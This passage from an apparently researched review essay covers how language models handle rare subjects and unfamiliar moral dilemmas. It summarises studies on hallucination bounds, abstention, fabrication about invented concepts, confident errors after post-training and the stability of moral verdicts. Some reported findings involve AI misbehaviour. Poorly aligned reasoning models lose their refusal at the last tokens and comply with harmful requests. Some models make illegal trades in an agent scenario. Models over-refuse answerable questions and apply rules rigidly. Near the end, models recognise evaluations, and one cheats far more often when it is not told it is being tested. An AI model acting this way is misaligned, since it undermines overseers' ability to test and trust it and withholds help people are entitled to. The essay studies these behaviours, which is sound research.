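The third condition can fail too. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether the model would refuse, and applied the classifier at every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and then stayed high, at about the level of well-aligned models. This chance then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the model complied.

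Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Disabling 3% of these heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. They also trained on only the examples with the largest drops, 1.7% of the usual safety data, and achieved about the same improvement as with all of it.

Well-aligned reasoning models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and in some, the refusal signal grew toward the end. This agrees with the late rise in refusal writing that Weng and colleagues found. Reasoning therefore does not inevitably cause the drop, which is a fault of particular models.

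In the models with the fault, cutting the reasoning short made refusals more frequent. If only extra depth mattered, less reasoning should have made them less frequent. But the experiment doesn't rule out that extra depth helps with rare concepts. The requests came from standard collections of harmful prompts, and the models had apparently recognized the harm well before the end of their reasoning, so additional passes could add little. When a request's danger depends on an obscure name, the model might need those passes to recognize the harm at all, and it could still lose the refusal at the last few tokens.

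## Are models less honest about rare subjects?

Accuracy is how often a model is right, while honesty here means that its answers reflect what it does and doesn't know. A model that knows nothing about an obscure painkiller can still answer honestly by telling the user that it doesn't recognize the brand and suggesting they ask a pharmacist. That answer would protect someone on warfarin about as well as the correct warning.

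Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models to describe randomly chosen subjects, such as people, businesses and paintings. Each answer either matched the subject, described something else or declined. If $W$ is the share of wrong descriptions and $A$ the share of abstentions, the share of failures in which a model made something up is:

$$B=\frac{W}{W+A}$$

The table applies this formula to the published rates for five models.

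| Model | Matched the subject | Wrong description | Declined | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.6% | 6.5% | 36.9% | 15% |

Gemma and Llama matched the same number of subjects, but when Gemma couldn't match a subject, it almost never declined to answer. GPT-4.1 matched far more subjects than either, but when it couldn't match one, it gave an answer anyway just as consistently as Gemma. A low value of $B$ can also reflect too much caution. Claude Opus 4.1 declined more than a third of the questions, and it could probably have answered many of them correctly. The table compares different models, all from 2024 and 2025, so it can't show whether rarity affects honesty. That requires comparing the same model's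 answers on common and rare subjects.

### Rare facts and improbable answers

Early research on rarity focused on accuracy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. They also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents. Its accuracy fell on the questions those documents covered, so the relationship is at least partly causal.

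*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found the same pattern. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. For unpopular ones, giving the model a relevant text to read helped more than making it larger. The paper's question set, PopQA, has since become a standard test of knowledge about obscure subjects.

Rarity can also make a model less accurate when it has all the facts it needs. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, although the rule was the same. It also did better with a shift of 13 letters, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. A model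 might similarly replace an unusual brand name with a more familiar one.

### Why a good predictor of text makes things up

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well must produce some hallucinations, even if its training data contains no errors. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining* as an example. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

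The argument starts by estimating how many facts are missing from the training data. Suppose ten training sentences each state someone's birthday. Four give Ana's, four give Ben's, one gives Carl's and one gives Dora's. Two of the ten sentences state a fact that occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 20% of further sentences would state a birthday that the training data lacks. To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability that a sentence states fact $i$, and let $n$ be the number of training sentences:

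$$\underbrace{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}}_{\text{expected share seen once}}\;\approx\;\underbrace{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}}_{\text{expected share still unseen}}$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$, which is close to 1 for any rare fact.

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated language model gives groups of statements roughly the probability they have in real text. The four birthdays it has seen make up only about 80% of what people write about birthdays, so it has to leave about 20% of its probability for other people's birthdays.

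But the training data doesn't show which of the unseen birthdays are true. Each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so nearly all of that 20% probability goes to false statements. So if a fifth of such facts occur exactly once in training, a calibrated base model that always answers will be wrong about a fifth of the time or more.

Kalai and Vempala's full result, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is:

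$$H\ge M-C-\frac{300\,F}{E}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the hallucination rate, $M$ is the share of facts seen exactly once, $C$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, $F$ is the number of true facts and $E$ is the number of possible false ones. For birthdays, $F/E$ is 1/364, so the third term alone is 0.82 and the formula guarantees nothing. The formula works for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

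*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap with a different proof. It showed that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in a test where half are true and half are false. If 20% of true birthdays are unseen, they make up 10% of the test. The model can't accept them without also accepting false ones, so it misjudges about 10% of the test. Doubling this gives a minimum error rate of about 20%. For birthdays, the correction that replaces the 0.82 is less than one percentage point.

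Neither proof makes assumptions about a model's layers, so a deeper network would have the same minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. The newer proof also covers other kinds of error, such as miscounting the letters in a word, but its result for arbitrary facts depends on the facts missing from training. The facts seen once are only used to estimate how many are missing. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to occur more than once. If a foreign brand's ingredient appeared a few dozen times in training and the model still gets it wrong, the error needs another explanation, such as limited memory.

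### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It escapes the bound because it predicts text very badly, since people seldom write that sentence. Later training can move a model partway in this direction. OpenAI's published results show that GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test worsened during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Kalai and Vempala connect this with the drop in hallucinations over the same stage. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately shifting a model's probability toward facts it had learned well reduced hallucinations.

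The way developers score models works against abstention. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than zero. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if:

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

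With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50% confidence. With a penalty of three points, it pays only above 75%.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the leading tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how these tests are scored, because a few hallucination tests can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

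### Familiar names and missing facts

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some sign that it lacks the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) reports such a sign in Gemma 2. Some features of the model's internal state were active for names it knew facts about, and others for names it didn't know. Strengthening the features for unknown names made the chat model decline questions about well-known subjects, while strengthening those for known names made it invent facts about subjects it didn't know. The researchers found these features in the base model, so chat training seems to have used a distinction that already existed.

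Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining to answer is the default and features for known names suppress it. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

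If models generally work this way, a completely unfamiliar name should be fairly safe, because nothing suppresses the default. The risk should be greatest for names that a model recognizes but knows little about. In one example from Anthropic, Claude was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write.

This could make false answers most common for half-known subjects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model attempts 99% of questions about famous subjects and gets 90% of those right, attempts 70% about half-known subjects and gets 30% of those right, and attempts 10% about unknown subjects and gets none right. It will give false answers to about 10%, 49% and 10% of all questions in the three groups.

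In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of false answer that match this account. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, they attributed the wrong answer to a real association with the name. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together. If the prediction changed little, they concluded that the answer had hardly anything to do with the subject.

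| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, based on an association | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, unconnected to the subject | 94% | 34% |

The 94% figure measures the model's ignorance but not its honesty about obscure subjects, because the task was to complete a sentence and the researchers had no category for abstentions.

Other results from Cheang and colleagues suggest that models can more easily admit ignorance of obscure subjects. Methods that read the model's internal state scored 0.86 to 0.93 at distinguishing unconnected errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on associations. When they trained the model to decline, it learned to do so for 82% of unconnected errors and 33% of associated ones. After such training, a model may therefore give fewer false answers about an obscure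 brand it has never encountered than about one it associates with the wrong ingredient.

Subjects that a model only partly knows probably account for a larger share of the errors of more capable models. In tests by Robertson and colleagues, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the subject wrongly in 55% of attempted answers, compared with 12% for large proprietary models. When an answer matched the subject, the researchers also checked three specific facts about it, and the error rate for those facts fell less, from about 52% to 27%.

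A model can also know the relevant fact and not use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for one decisive detail. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The researchers attribute the errors to the model following a more frequent association instead of the detail in the prompt. If so, it matters how rare a subject is compared with the alternatives. A model could mistake a moderately well-known painkiller for a much more famous one with a similar name.

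### Concepts that do not exist

Invented subjects are a cleaner test of honesty, since anything a model states about them is made up. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 such subjects, including "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining pieces of real concepts. They kept only those that did not occur in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens.

Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. They failed to express doubt 16% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was larger for the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 6% and 42% on a sample of invented terms. The models often had enough information to doubt that a concept existed, but did not use it when the question assumed it did. The warfarin question also assumes that the painkiller exists, because asking whether it is safe implies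 that it is a real medicine with known effects.

The models differed greatly in how often they made something up. Gemma 3 12B did so 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7%, although the Llama model also abstained relatively often on real concepts. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings for 51% of the sampled terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Medical training reduced false answers about invented medical terms from 90% to 47% in a version of Gemma 3 but increased them from 67% to 76% in a version of Mistral.

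Jung and Gonen then compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which occurred at most 15 times in the text collection, and with common ones, which occurred at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, how often models abstained on invented concepts correlated strongly with how often they abstained on rare ones (0.78) and weakly with how often they abstained on common ones (0.31). The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, such as by saying they were uncertain.

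So models seem to treat a very rare concept much like one that doesn't exist. But the comparison measured only whether they abstained, and counted a correct explanation of a rare term the same as a fabricated one. It therefore doesn't show how often models are wrong about rare concepts.

Models can also give false information when they abstain. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions, and 11 contained false information about something related. For instance, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that a "Delta Air train crash" had happened, then described an unrelated incident that appears to be fictitious.

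### Confident errors after post-training

A wrong answer is less dangerous if the model gives it a low probability, because a developer can use that probability to filter answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested how post-training affects this signal. They asked five base models and their chat versions 22,267 factual questions, taken from PopQA and a set of general trivia called TriviaQA. They defined a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the $T$ tokens of its answer:

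$$\bar p=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 has a confidence of 0.956, just above the paper's 0.95 threshold for confident answers.

The base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, and the chat models each gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. These multiples exaggerate the loss of reliability because the chat models also gave more confident correct answers. But the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the same counts, still rose substantially, from about 3–4% in the base models to between 11% and 26% in the chat models.

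The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training in one table but rises in another. The chat version of Mistral 7B makes 1,366 confident errors in the first table and 1,630 in the second. Confident errors still increase greatly in both tables. They also increase across a separate series of Llama 3.1 8B models released at successive stages of training, from 63 to 258, then 621 and finally 852.

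Confident errors were most frequent for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month. These subjects are obscure but not the most obscure, so the result is compatible with the idea that partly learned names lead to the most confident errors.

Huang and colleagues also checked how highly models ranked the true answer when they were confidently wrong. In Mistral 7B, the median rank of the true answer's first token was 42 for PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 6 for TriviaQA, which covers better-known ones. In Qwen3 8B, the median ranks were 16 and 5. The models usually weren't close to the right answer for obscure subjects, which suggests they lacked the knowledge. However, the two question sets differ in more than popularity, and these ranks cover only confident errors.

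The results give little support to late processing as the cause. In logit lens measurements, the chat version of Mistral settled, on average, on its confident wrong answers at layer 28.4 of 32 and on its confident correct answers at layer 27.3. Qwen3 8B settled on both kinds of answer at about layer 35 of 36.

These results concern the probabilities inside a model, and under the standard prompt the models only had to give a name. A more direct test of honesty was to tell the models to answer "I do not know" when unsure, and they did poorly. In one chat model, the instruction removed only 6% of confident errors but also about a third of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues blame a training method that keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, even when the model knows nothing about the subject. Limiting that gap during a long training run reduced confident errors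 by up to 35%.

### Tests that let a model leave facts out

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave models more opportunity to be honest by asking for every fact they knew about a subject and telling them to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that a collection of reference texts supported, and recall, the share of the reference facts that the model mentioned. They divided subjects into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata.

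| Model | Recall (low / middle / high popularity) | Precision (low / middle / high popularity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% / 28.5% / 38.7% | 75.7% / 74.5% / 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% / 27.7% / 36.2% | 51.2% / 51.0% / 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% / 5.9% / 8.1% | 51.1% / 53.3% / 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 mentioned fewer of the facts about less popular subjects, but its statements about them were almost as reliable. This is how an honest model with incomplete knowledge should behave. The 3.5-point difference in its precision could be due to chance, given samples of 1,000 statements per group. DeepSeek's precision was about 12 points lower for less popular subjects than for the most popular ones, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

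The prompt may have helped keep precision steady by telling the models that they might list 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Even the least popular subjects had substantial Wikipedia articles, so the test did not cover anything as obscure as a painkiller sold in one small country. When asked about 100 invented subjects, GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

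Letting a model reason longer can make it say more without making it more reliable. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects. At high effort it did so for 15, and its recall rose from 17% to 31% while its precision fell from 85% to 77%. But in Jung and Gonen's tests, GPT-OSS 20B explained a smaller share of invented terms at medium effort (41%) than at low effort (55%).

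One study of medical coding found only a very weak link between rarity and fabrication. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could match phrases from hospital discharge summaries to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist. The models invented slightly more codes for rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.039, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation.

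However, Born and colleagues counted how often concepts occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in training data. They also don't mention using the logarithm of frequency, and without it a few very common concepts can dominate a correlation. More importantly, a disease can be common while its code is rare. A model's training data may mention high blood pressure millions of times but seldom include the long number that stands for it. Most of the codes may have been rare in the training data, even those for common diseases. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, though this matters less when counting nonexistent codes than when comparing accuracy.

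### More ignorance or less honesty?

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from combining two quantities. If $K$ is the share of questions a model can answer correctly and $a$ is the share of the remaining questions on which it abstains, then its rate of false answers is:

$$\text{false answers}=(1-K)(1-a)$$

Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions about common subjects and 30% of questions about rare ones, and admits ignorance on half the questions it can't answer in each group. It is equally honest about both, but it gives false answers to 5% of the common questions and 35% of the rare ones. To give false answers to only 5% of the rare questions, it would have to admit ignorance on 93% of those it couldn't answer.

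The evidence that $K$ falls with rarity is strong. Cheang and colleagues mostly measured this drop, because their model had no real opportunity to abstain. The evidence on $a$ is more mixed. GPT-5.4's steady precision suggests that a model can abstain more when it knows less, while DeepSeek's lower precision suggests that that model doesn't abstain enough. The studies of familiar names indicate that $a$ may be lowest for moderately popular subjects, where a model recognizes the name but doesn't know the fact.

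Slow processing of rare names could also reduce $a$ if the sign that a name is unfamiliar came too late to affect the answer, but these studies don't test that. They do support simpler explanations, such as rewards for guessing and questions worded as if the subject exists.

Looking up the answer can make models invent less, but they still make mistakes. When Born and colleagues gave the models five real codes to choose from for each phrase, invented codes almost disappeared, although the models still missed about three quarters of the correct answers. Jung and Gonen observed that web search often helps chatbots abstain on invented concepts, because the search finds nothing. They warn that a search for a rare term may return a few results and still lead to a false answer. For the foreign painkiller, a single pharmacy page listing ibuprofen would be enough to identify the drug, if the model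 searches for the brand before it gives advice.

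## Are value judgments less reliable in unfamiliar situations?

Admitting ignorance is a good answer when a model lacks a fact, but some questions call for a judgment that can't be looked up. Suppose the ship's cook asks whether to tell the captain that his crewmate hit his head, even though the crewmate begged him not to. Thoughtful people could disagree, so researchers can't simply count correct answers.

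Researchers can check whether a model is consistent, meaning that it gives the same verdict when only the wording changes. They can also check whether it follows stated principles, such as a company's published rules or an ethical theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) combines these two checks by pairing four moral scenarios with three schools of thought, including utilitarianism. It asks three questions for each pair and compares a model's answers only within that pair. A third standard is agreement with considered human judgment, which is what people conclude after thinking a case through, but surveys usually have to rely on quick answers.

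A model that always told the cook to inform the captain would be perfectly consistent, even when this was bad advice. But a model should change its answer when a new detail matters morally, so *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studies changes of context that reverse people's judgments.

### Rare situations made of common words

The cook's question contains no rare words. A small vocabulary can describe an enormous number of situations, most of which nobody has ever written about. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses only 62 different words in 54 stories about damaging a neighbor's property. In one, a stranger threatens to kill a man's son unless the man paints over a mural by the neighbor's daughter. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) makes the trolley problem less familiar by putting five lobsters or five sentient robots on the track.

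Word frequency is therefore a poor measure of how familiar a situation is, and counting situations in training data accurately would be much harder than counting words. If a model judges badly in a strange situation described in everyday words, slow recognition of rare words can't be the reason. The model might still combine the details too late, as in the race condition that Lepori and colleagues described, but the studies of moral judgment below did not look for this inside the models.

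### How much wording alone can change a verdict

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models as agents facing three new dilemmas. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would trigger an intervention, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same facts, varied the stakes across five levels, and sampled 100 answers for each combination.

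They then measured how much the share of answers choosing a given action differed between the five versions:

$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{0.30}}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance between versions at stakes level $j$, minus the variance expected from chance, and 0.30 is the largest possible variance. If a model intervenes in 80%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90% of runs on the five versions at every level, its stability $S$ is 0.92. If it always intervenes in two versions and never in the other three, $S$ is 0.

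Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates on two versions of the same dilemma, at the same stakes, differed by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. Chance can't explain gaps of this size, since the standard error of a rate based on 100 answers is at most 5 points. But these are each model's largest gaps, and the dilemmas were chosen to have two defensible options.

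Smaller edits to everyday dilemmas change models' verdicts much less often. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 2,939 dilemmas posted on Reddit in early 2025. Edits such as removing a background sentence or changing the weather reversed 7.5% of verdicts. Most of these reversals could be chance, because verdicts also change on 4–13% of prompts when the same prompt is repeated. Telling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3% of verdicts.

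Neither study compares familiar situations with unfamiliar ones. The closest evidence comes from an older, published scenario in which an agent can trade on inside information. Libert and colleagues report that paraphrasing this scenario changed the rate of illegal trading by up to 88.7 percentage points, so wording can matter even when a scenario has been published. In a separate test of seven models on the original wording, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade at any level of randomness the researchers tested. They may have recognized the scenario, or they may have refused because insider trading is more clearly wrong than either option in the new dilemmas.

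### Exceptions to well-known rules

Jin and colleagues tested whether models can judge when it is acceptable to break a rule. They used 148 stories about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool, a rule invented for a summer camp. They asked people in the United States whether an exception was acceptable. For example, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone whose flight left in three hours skip the line. The models had to predict the majority's view.

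The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both wrongly allowing and wrongly forbidding an exception. InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the last column, it answered questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose from an exception before judging each case.

| Rule | Always forbidding | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
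| Cutting in line | 33 | 42 | 62 |
| Damaging property | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| Cannonballing (invented rule) | 33 | 50 | 54 |
| All stories | 46 | 54 | 64 |

Random guessing scored 49 overall. In 98.5% of its errors, InstructGPT forbade something that most people would allow. In 79% of cases, its explanation quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances.

The experiment is good evidence that early models were rigid, but it doesn't show that they were more rigid about unfamiliar rules. If familiarity made the difference, the rule about lines should have been easier than the invented one. InstructGPT did better on the invented rule, and did better on the rule about lines only when it was given the guiding questions. On the property rule, it did no better than a program that always said no. The sets also differ in length and in how often people accepted an exception, and InstructGPT's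 score for the invented rule varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

Some newer models are still rigid, though not always on the side of the rules. In another dilemma from Libert and colleagues, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy. The agent's instructions are to link to an online document if possible, but the customer clearly wants a direct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the direct answer. The researchers then removed the conflict, so that everyone involved preferred the same option. In half of these cases it was the link, because the company's internal documents contained errors and the customer was happy to read the policy online. They scored the results as:

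$$P=2c-1$$

Here $c$ is the share of runs in which the model chose the option everyone preferred. Claude scored 0.43, which means it chose that option in about 72% of runs. If it was right whenever everyone preferred a direct answer, it chose the link in only about 43% of the runs where everyone preferred the link. GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.0, although its choices had been unstable when the parties disagreed.

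### Familiar stories with a changed detail

A model can seem to have good judgment because it has learned the usual answers to well-known cases. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, to give them a very different meaning. They had 374 people and four models rate the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

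| Change to the scenario | Average human rating | GPT-4o mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing an elevator before an elderly neighbor gets in → an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

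On average, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.2 points and the models' by 0.4 to 1.25. The correlation between human and model ratings fell from at least 0.97 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the changed ones.

A high correlation on the original actions was easy to reach because people rated every one of them at least 1.9 points above or below neutral. A judge who gave all the good actions one score and all the bad actions another would correlate at 0.99 with the published averages. Many of the changed actions fall near the middle of the scale, where agreement requires finer distinctions, so some drop in the correlation was likely for any imperfect judge. Condemning someone for shutting out a mosquito is still a mistake, though.

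The models may have treated the odd words as typing errors, although the instructions said that surprising words were intentional. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalize from similar text instead of similar meaning. The trap result supports this more than an effect of rarity, because GPT-4o mini still disapproved of trapping rats, which is surely more common than trapping stray cats. The other models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of that Llama model trained on psychology experiments. All are now old, and a model that reasons before answering might well detect such changes.

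*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) separates recognition from judgment more directly. Some of its prompts begin "You know the Trolley Problem", while others describe the runaway trolley without naming the problem, because the name might trigger an answer learned in training. The situation is the same in both, so different verdicts would suggest that the name matters. But a model could still recognize the problem from the description alone.

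### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Translation can make a dilemma less familiar without changing its content. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes into 107 languages and asked 19 models which of two groups the car should save in each. They compared the models' answers with human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with about 40 million responses.

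The researchers calculated how often each model saved humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over those of lower status. They compared these six shares, $p_i$, with the human shares, $q_i$:

$$\text{misalignment}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}(p_i-q_i)^2}$$

Misalignment scores can range from 0 to 2.45, and only three models scored below 0.6. For most models, misalignment had no significant correlation with the number of people who speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.57 in Maltese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Refusals, by contrast, weaken in low-resource languages in many small models.

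The number of speakers is a poor proxy for the amount of training text. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but little text online, while Icelandic has few speakers and comparatively much text. A model can also get a low misalignment score without understanding anything. If people's six shares were 80%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%, a model that chose at random would have shares of 50% and a misalignment of only 0.50. A model that always saved the larger group, as most people would, could score worse because it chose that group more consistently than people do. Similar scores in common and rare languages therefore don't show that judgments are equally reliable.

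People's moral choices can shift when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, so human answers are not a fixed standard either. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also warn that the Moral Machine describes people's choices and does not prescribe what a car should do.

The researchers also measured consistency, which is easier to interpret. They gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages, ranging from English and Chinese to Khmer and Uyghur. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin flips. But this figure combines all 14 languages, so it doesn't show whether answers were less consistent in the rare ones. Libert and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gausen and colleagues on whether models disclose that they are AI. In that study, the phrasing of a question affected disclosure more than its language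 did.

### Rare values and conflicting principles

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that Anthropic's model Claude expressed in real conversations. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many contexts. Many others appeared in particular contexts, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice. Values therefore have a long tail, with many that are rarely expressed. But a value can be rare in conversations because few users raise the subject, even if the training data discusses it at length. Counting how often Claude expresses a value also doesn't show whether it does so at the right moments.

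Developers try to guide value judgments with a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. When two of its principles conflict, the model has to prioritize one. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force such a choice and tested twelve leading models on them. The models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they strongly disagreed with each other as in other scenarios.

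This link is partly logical. If a rule clearly requires one answer and half of the models give another, that half must be breaking the rule. The study attributes much of the trouble to the specifications, which contain contradictions, wording open to interpretation, and guidance too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones. It also found that model families systematically favored different values. If strange situations merely confused the models, their disagreements would probably be more haphazard.

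Ambiguity is therefore the better-supported explanation, but the researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts and did not measure how rare those conflicts were. An unusual conflict could be hard because the specification doesn't clearly cover it, because the model's training data included nothing like it, or both.

Models can disagree even about famous dilemmas. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models would divert the trolley and one declined to choose. All eight, when pressed, justified a man's theft of a drug to save his wife. Their answers varied more on the lifeboat dilemma, which is also a textbook case. By contrast, hardly anyone has written about the elderly mosquito, but the right verdict is fairly clear.

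### When an unusual situation looks like a test

Researchers usually have to stage rare situations, and a staged emergency can make a model suspect a test. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

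A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it and still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal state as well as its answers. A judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

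One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and the experiment tested cheating, not moral dilemmas.

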